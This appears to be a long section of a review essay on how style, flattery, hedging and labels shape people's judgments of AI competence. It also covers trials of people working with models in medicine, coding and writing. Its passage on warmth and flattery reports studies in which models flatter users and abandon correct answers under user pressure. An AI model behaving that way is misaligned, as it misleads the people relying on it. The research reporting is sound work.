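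## Experiments on how conversational style changes perceived competence

People who judge a model from a few answers also respond to how it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made the participants more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

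### Length and confidence

In these experiments, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its answer being right. Chatbots do not normally display this number, so participants had to rely on the explanation alone.

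The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's on two measures, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, six of them right. Ana puts the chance of a right answer at 60% every time, so her calibration is perfect, but she cannot tell which answers to use. Ben says 95% for each right answer and 85% for each wrong one. His discrimination is perfect, but he is far too confident in the wrong answers.

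Researchers score calibration by grouping similar confidence estimates, measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Ana's calibration error is 0 and Ben's is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ben scores 1 and Ana scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

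With the models' ordinary explanations, people did worse than the models' internal confidence on both measures.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's errors came mainly from overconfidence. The researchers made this more likely by deliberately including many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o answered 85% of a large set of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The low discrimination scores are more worrying, because participants read an explanation for every answer and still did little better than guessing.

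To test the effect of length, the researchers had the models justify the same answers at length, briefly or not at all. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A long explanation gives a reader more chances to find a mistake, but few of these participants knew enough to find one. Those who had GPT-3.5's help got 51% of the questions right, about the same as GPT-3.5 itself.

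### Admitting doubt

Participants were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". This would be sensible if models chose these phrases according to their internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of answers whose phrasing matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, participants' calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and their discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.69. These figures exaggerate the improvement because the researchers picked the cut-offs between "sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, calibration error still fell to 0.20 and discrimination rose to 0.65.

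Better-matched wording did not help people answer more questions correctly. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still can't correct it unless they know a better one.

Research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) shows that the doubts models express often don't match their internal confidence. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied the consequences in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), using a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find and place it. The AI seldom asked what the person meant, even when the description was vague. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

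The researchers then showed 210 people recordings of the AI's moves, changing its messages but not the moves. People who saw the original messages but not the board accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

However, Poelitz and colleagues knew which moves were wrong and put the doubts there, whereas a real model has to guess. When they placed the doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones, people deferred to the doubts without making better decisions. The researchers conclude that such hedging can do more harm than good.

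Hedging that is unrelated to accuracy can make a model look less able than it is. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges on a random 50, a user who ignores the hedged answers will avoid about 10 mistakes but lose about 40 correct answers. A refusal can mislead even more, because the user sees no attempt and may not know whether the model couldn't answer or its developer trained it to decline.

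### Warmth and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested its effects on 1,604 people. In the first experiment, half of them read a made-up story about a personal conflict and imagined themselves in it. In the second, the other half discussed a conflict of their own with GPT-4o. Participants who were told that they had behaved well rated the quality of the answers 9% higher than the others did. They also trusted the model's capability and reliability 6% more in the first experiment and 8% more in the second. Participants were about as likely to call the model objective whether or not it took their side.

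The comparison model was far from balanced. In the live conversations, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being condemned, so these results do not show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested a wider range of answers. About 1,000 people read stories about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI's answer that ranged from critical through neutral to extravagantly flattering. Readers judged the AI more competent when its answers were neutral or mildly supportive than when they were critical, but perceived competence fell when the answers became flattering. This drop was clearest for conflicts at work. People seem to notice heavy flattery and think less of the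 AI for it, at least when reading about someone else's conflict.

The agreeableness of ordinary chatbots may be harder to notice. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement. People trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, rating it 3.73 out of 5 on average compared with 4.26. The flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic.

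All four versions scored 53–54% on a standard knowledge test, but they differed greatly on a test in which a user keeps arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. People had not seen these tests when they rated the versions, and they had been discussing matters of opinion, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate model. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may also have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement.

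Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, and trained five models on them. Error rates on factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. Training three of the models on cold, concise replies had no such effect, so the cause was probably the warmth and not the extra training.

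Developers may have found ways to avoid this loss of reliability, because the models are now old and the researchers used a fairly simple training method. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that instructing two models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training them to be. Still, four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A specialist who relied on those scores would have missed the problem, and a user who enjoyed the conversation might have missed it too.

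Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of sounding human, which is different from being agreeable, by comparing machine-like answers with ones that used phrases such as "Hey there". The friendlier wording affected how moral people considered the model, but the researchers reported no such effect on trust in its capability. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, the human-like "Morgan" differed from the black box in more than its name, so the name itself may have had little effect.

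### Leaderboards and style control

Public leaderboards that rank models by popular vote have the same problem. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then gives each language model a strength, β, such that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If voters favour long answers, a model can win more than half of its contests against an equally strong model simply by writing more. By 2024, the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they should.

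In August of that year, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control", which adds a term for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length on votes. A regression estimates γ and all the models' strengths together, and it can separate them because the same model writes longer answers in some contests than in others.

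Suppose models A and B are equally strong, A's answers are three times as long as B's, and γ is 0.5. Then z is 0.5, and A wins σ(0.25), or 56%, of the votes. The original formula would give A a higher strength estimate, while the new one accounts for A's extra votes by the length of its answers.

Li and colleagues also controlled for headings, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

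The adjusted ranking may deny a model credit it deserved, because a long answer may win by including the working that a reader needs. Ibrahim and colleagues found that longer answers were slightly more accurate, with error rates about 0.3 percentage points lower for every 100 extra characters. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest randomised trials of length and formatting.

Tone also affects votes. *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis by Arena, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Controlling for tone and emojis lowered the rank of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. A correct answer in a dry style seems to be at a disadvantage, though cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways.

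Some voters may be choosing the answer they would rather read, which is reasonable. The ratings that Wu and Aji collected in *Style Over Substance* are harder to defend. Among answers with deliberate flaws, those with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Developers also train models on people's preferences, so a style that wins votes can become more common. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this is one reason models write convincing explanations for doubtful answers. The effect may require little data, since *From Lists to Emojis* reports that making less than 1% of the preference data favour a particular format was enough to introduce a significant bias.

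### Knowing or suspecting that AI wrote it

People tend to rate a text lower if they know that AI wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found this in experiments on creative writing, and several attempts to remove the effect failed. According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research, believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In some of the experiments, participants read the same text with different labels, so the text's quality cannot explain the difference.

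This effect is 0.24 standard deviations, which is small compared with the variation between readers. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 57% chance that a random reader who thinks a person wrote the text will rate it higher than a random reader who thinks AI wrote it.

Labels seem to matter more when people compare texts directly. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues) found that raters could not tell human and AI texts apart without labels. With labels, they preferred the text labeled "human" by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. A label may be enough to decide between two texts that seem equally good.

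A lower rating doesn't always mean a lower opinion of AI's ability. In the creative writing experiments, people seemed to rate the work lower because they found it less authentic, and a reader can find a poem inauthentic while admiring its technique. When University of Michigan researchers told people that AI had written a message such as an apology, those people judged the sender, calling them lazy and insincere. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) is more relevant to competence, because people thought content with an AI label was less likely to be accurate.

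Readers can also suspect AI without a label, for example from stock phrases or a familiar "AI voice". Research reviewed in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found that people trust AI-written content less in settings where they believe AI and human writing are mixed. Correct work that merely sounds like a chatbot might therefore seem shallow, though Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that readers often guess wrongly.

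Such guesses can also distort people's view of AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the pictures they like to human artists, whoever made them. Suppose someone sees 100 AI pictures, half of them good, and wrongly credits 30 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones to people. Only 20 of the 60 pictures they recognise as AI's are good, so they would conclude that a third of AI's pictures are good, when in fact half are.

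### Whether knowledge protects a judge

People who think they know a subject are not clearly better at judging a model's answers about it. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right with those who expected to get fewer. For GPT-3.5, the first group had a discrimination score of 0.60 and the second 0.58, and their calibration errors were almost identical. But this comparison tested self-confidence more than expertise. The median participant expected to get only 30% to 45% right, depending on the topic, so the sample probably included few domain specialists.

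The evidence on knowledge of AI is also weak. Cheng and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were just as susceptible to flattery, but they measured knowledge by how many AI models someone had heard of. Chatbot Arena's voters had sought out a website for comparing models, so they probably knew more about AI than most people do, and they still favoured long answers. We can't infer much from either group about people who build or study AI professionally.

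Knowing about a bias may not be enough to escape it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a warning changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without reducing the chatbot's influence on them. In *Beauty Is Human*, people who looked for technical errors, the usual advice for spotting AI pictures, were as likely as anyone to attribute their favourite pictures to human artists.

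Being able to check the work seems to help more. In the puzzle experiment, people who could not see the board but received precise descriptions and well-placed doubts caught mistakes about as well as people who could see it. Poelitz and colleagues also review earlier research which found that whether people accept a model's answers depends more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. A programmer can run an agent's code and ignore how confidently the agent describes it, but a tenant who asks the same model about a lease may have only the wording of the answer to judge.

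## Trials of people working with a model

In most of the experiments on style, researchers wrote the questions and participants only judged the answers. A tenant with a lease problem also has to write the question, and may not know which clause to mention. Trials in which people write their own questions measure how much the result depends on the user, and some also test whether users can tell how good the result was.

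### Medical questions from the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared how well three models did alone with how well members of the public did using them. They gave 1,298 British adults written cases ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined that they were the patient, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

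The models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of a case. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of doing so were about 1.8 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

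A doctor who pasted whole cases into one of these models would have thought it excellent at naming conditions, but a lay person using the same model would have done better with a search engine.

Information was lost both before and after the model answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of people wrote one down.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

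Users then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than chance.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, and users listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. But the control group answered the same questions and did better than the people who used a model.

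Doctors ask about symptoms that patients may not know are important. In a 1975 study described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A model that asked the right questions could presumably recover much of what users leave out.

Newer models may be better at this, but nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with members of the public and current models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) offers partial evidence. Five newer models correctly judged how urgently a patient needed care in 70.1% of cases when the prompt read like a patient's message, and in 63.6% when it read like an exam question. Everyday wording alone doesn't seem to confuse them, although the two kinds of prompt also had different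 background instructions.

But researchers prepared those messages, and a real patient may leave out the symptom that matters. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people. When another AI played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than human users did, and its results on individual cases did not predict how well people did on them.

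Doctors know what to tell a model, but in early trials they gained little from using one. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial. In a 2026 trial, AI improved their diagnoses, but doctors with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

### Whether people can learn to ask better

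If so much depends on the user, training people to write better prompts should help, but the randomised evidence is thin. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), undergraduates revised construction engineering with lecture slides only, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and a structured method for writing prompts. On the test afterwards, students with the assistant alone scored 15.7 on average, only slightly more than the 15.4 of those with slides only, while those who also had the prompting method scored 18.9.

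That experiment had only 95 students, according to the review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). The review also describes a less encouraging trial, in which students with guided access to AI did no better on an unassisted exam than students with unrestricted access or none. Both experiments measured what students learned, not the quality of the model's answers, and a prompting method might improve learning just by making students think harder about the material. Neither result shows that a short course would have helped the Oxford participants, and Anthropic's usage records suggest only a modest advantage for experienced users.

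A user can also improve on what the model does alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people looked up information with assistants that search a set of documents before answering, and together they were more accurate than the assistants alone. With human help, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) did as well as one with 70 billion. Perhaps these users could check the answers more easily than the Oxford participants could check a diagnosis.

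But their ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. On most questions about usability and satisfaction, people rated the better-performing models no higher than the smallest one, which had 3 billion parameters. They did notice some of the difference, since they found the largest model more reliable than the middle one.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how well experienced programmers can judge whether AI saves them time. The 16 developers all worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public, and had an average of five years' experience on their own project.

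The developers listed real tasks from these projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each one. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 AI specialists to forecast the result.

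| Source of the estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---:|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| AI specialists' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but it had taken 119.

The AI specialists had a detailed description of the trial and a financial reason to forecast accurately, but they did no better than the economists and worse than the developers. Their knowledge of AI evidently didn't keep them from overestimating its usefulness, at least in this unusual setting, where people worked on code they already knew extremely well. The measured slowdown is uncertain, with an error range of 2% to 39%.

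The developers were still reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. But someone who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

The developers also lost time in small ways that were easy to overlook. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. In a post titled *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes looking at social media while the AI was working and staying there long after it had finished, though this happened much less during the trial.

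METR was concerned that people would read too much into the slowdown, for example by concluding that AI tools are not useful in general (METR, 2025). Becker and colleagues had also warned against this conclusion, and thought that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### METR's later results

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both margins of error included the possibility of no effect.

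METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the trial underestimated the effect. Some enthusiasts refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

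Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the others. It would save her four hours out of 20, or 20%. If she keeps two of those four out of the trial, it will record a saving of two hours out of 16, or 12.5%. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

The 2025 slowdown therefore doesn't show how current agents perform. The second trial doesn't prove a large speed-up either, because METR calls the result very weak evidence of the speed-up's size.

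METR has since tried cheaper methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers, mostly programmers and researchers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that knowing about the 2025 trial made their estimates more accurate, but it may instead have made them too cautious.

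In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) explains that people can truthfully report a larger gain in speed than in value. In one of its examples, writing a document takes an hour, and AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. If an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between the two tasks, both before and after AI, she finishes four documents and four code changes a day with AI. That work would once have taken 24 hours, so she seems to be working three times as fast.

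Before AI, though, she would not have chosen to make four code changes. She produced four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day, and the same work now takes 4.8 hours, a speed-up of only 1.67. METR assumes for illustration that the value of her day is √(documents × code changes). That value has risen from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a factor of 2.24.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a similar model to estimate the effect at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, total output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up important code less than trivial code. Some colleagues disagree. The figure would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose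 or if people use it to build things they barely need.

The person who feels faster may also be passing work on to someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted in May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

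### Simple tasks

Predicted and actual times are easier to compare on everyday tasks that many people can repeat. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 24 such tasks in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, including adding 27 and 56 and naming five Olympic medallists. One sample of Americans predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

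People expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI, but it took 86. They predicted their time working alone much more accurately, expecting 99 seconds and taking 94. They therefore expected AI to save nearly a minute, but it saved about seven seconds, which could have been due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower.

A better model might not have helped much, because writing the prompt took 49 of the 86 seconds. People found that the tasks took somewhat less effort with AI, and may have mistaken this for speed.

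A few minutes' practice with AI made people's judgement worse. In another experiment, some people first did two tasks with AI and others did two alone. When everyone could then choose, those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Months of use might teach people more, although the developers in METR's first trial had already spent tens or hundreds of hours with language models.

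### Why personal experience is weak evidence

Enthusiasts and sceptics both cite their own experience with the tools, as Karpathy and Hotz did. But users don't see what would have happened otherwise. A programmer who feels faster may be slower, and a patient who gets a useless answer may have left out the detail that would have produced a good one.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies covering many kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only ten of the studies told any participants the right answer after each case.

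When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When participants got both the explanations and the right answers, the pair tended to do better, though that result could be due to chance. No study had randomly varied whether people learned the right answers, so the evidence that learning them helps is tentative.

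Without that information, people have to rely on other signs of quality, which can mislead even specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% of the time with one. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

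Misjudging an AI's competence can also reduce how much people gain when it improves. In a theoretical model from *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), people who overrate an AI put too little effort into each project, and a more capable AI can then make overall results worse. People who underrate it put in too much effort, so they still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

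A developer who wants better evidence could copy METR's method by listing tasks in advance, tossing a coin to decide which ones to do with AI, and timing them all. But METR's first trial had a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points after 246 tasks. With 60 tasks that varied as much, the margin would be about twice as wide, so a trial of that size could reliably detect only a very large effect.

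## Specialists and lay readers judging the same output

Two people using the same model can get very different answers because they ask different questions. Researchers can remove this difference by giving specialists and lay readers the same finished texts, without saying whether a person or an AI wrote them. If domain specialists notice faults that lay readers miss, lay readers should rate the texts more favourably. This would be the opposite of the pattern in the surveys, where AI specialists were more optimistic than the public.

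Trained writers have disliked AI-written literary passages that other readers preferred. But specialists sometimes prefer the AI's work too. In one experiment, law professors chose AI answers over their colleagues' three times out of four.

### Imitations of famous authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programmes, to imitate well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. They wrote up to 450 words with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, got the same instructions.

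The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, but never their own work. Another 516 British and American readers, who had a college degree but no special training in writing, also judged such pairs. In one task, readers chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw a passage by the original author and chose the one that matched its style more closely.

The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers compared its new passages with the human ones in the same way.

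| Task and readers | Odds ratio, instructions only | AI's share of choices | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI's share of choices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quality, trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style match, trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style match, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI and one below 1 favours the human writers, but these ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1 − p)/p. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the first by the second, which gives (p/(1 − p))². A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, whereas ordinary odds of 0.13 would mean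 about 12%.

Before fine-tuning, trained writers and lay readers were about 30 percentage points apart on quality and disagreed about whether the AI's writing was better. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, and the gap was about 12 points. The trained writers' first verdict fairly described what these chatbots produced from a long and careful prompt, but it was a poor guide to what a language model could write, since they rejected GPT-4o before fine-tuning and preferred it afterwards.

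The two rounds are not perfectly comparable, because the first pooled three models and 50 authors while the second used one model and 30 authors. The fine-tuned model had also processed everything an author had published, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever else they had read. This advantage probably mattered most for matching style, where the trained writers' opinion changed most.

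Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that trained writers dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the first set of AI passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first set, the more strongly Pangram flagged a passage, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. The link was much weaker among general readers. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect among trained writers, and most of it remains unexplained.

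### Faults and taste

Readers also had to explain their choices. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the explanations of the 28 writers with those of 131 lay judges. The lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. The writers paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and how particular images worked.

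Some of the writers' complaints seem to be about real faults. Two writers independently objected that an imitation of Annie Ernaux over-explained its characters' relationships. But one lay judge asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were so unbearably long. Wallace was known for very long sentences, so this reader had missed the point of the imitation, but disliking long sentences does not mean overlooking a mistake.

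The trained writers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. Their agreement on the quality of the first set of passages was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The writers may have noticed the same faults, or their courses may have taught them the same taste. They may also have read more carefully, since they earned $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. But careless reading alone doesn't explain the general readers' choices, because it would have pulled them towards 50%, and they chose the fine-tuned AI 70% of the time.

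In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that conflicting verdicts on AI fiction come largely from taste. They used 1,471 stories from five existing datasets to identify which features, such as sentence length or changes of mood, best predicted each of 101 readers' ratings. Most lay readers fell into a group that valued readability and a rich vocabulary, while most experts fell into one that cared more about theme, rhetorical variety and emotional development. However, each dataset contained only one kind of reader, and the experts rated different stories from the lay readers, on different questionnaires. This could explain some of the difference in their preferences.

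Lay readers have liked AI writing for some time. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate poets from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations. They were more likely to think a person had written the imitations than to think a person had written the real poems.

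In a second experiment, described by Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. Participants who did not know who had written the poems preferred the AI's. When participants were told that AI had written a poem, they rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, even if a human had written it. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI's imitations were simpler and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

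Davis (2024) took the opposite view in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. But Davis is a computer scientist who knew which poems came from ChatGPT, so his reply does not show how poets would have rated the poems blind. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that in a more recent blind quiz run by the New York Times, over 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

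Lay raters who disagree with specialists are not always more lenient. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of the same summaries by experts, crowd workers and two language models. On consistency, which usually means whether a summary agrees with its source, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35, worse than chance, while Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.65. The experts gave mostly high marks for consistency, so leniency is unlikely to explain the crowd's disagreement. The crowd workers also failed to distinguish consistency from the other three qualities they were rating.

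Researchers could separate disagreements about errors from disagreements about taste by showing lay readers the specialists' reasons and letting them choose again. A reader would probably change her mind about an answer after learning that it cited an invented court case. But she might still prefer a simple paragraph to a subtle one after hearing every argument for the subtle one.

### Medical answers

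Medicine should be a better test of fault-finding, because whether advice is wrong doesn't depend on the reader's taste. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early model, answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered on a health website. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate.

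About 100 lay people then read a selection of the answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. They also said they would be about as likely to follow the less accurate AI advice as the doctors'. In a separate experiment, lay people who tried to tell AI answers from doctors' answers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

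These results suggest that lay people barely notice inaccurate advice, but the four physicians who rated accuracy knew that AI had written the answers. An answer also counted as less accurate if one physician called it accurate and the other three answered "maybe", so not every answer in the less accurate group contained a clear mistake.

Knowing the source of the answers seems to have strongly affected the physicians' ratings. Three of the four physicians later rated the doctors' answers as well, and considered them more accurate and complete than the AI's. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. Their ratings were therefore closer to the lay readers' than to those of the first group. Both groups of physicians were very small, though, and may have differed in other ways.

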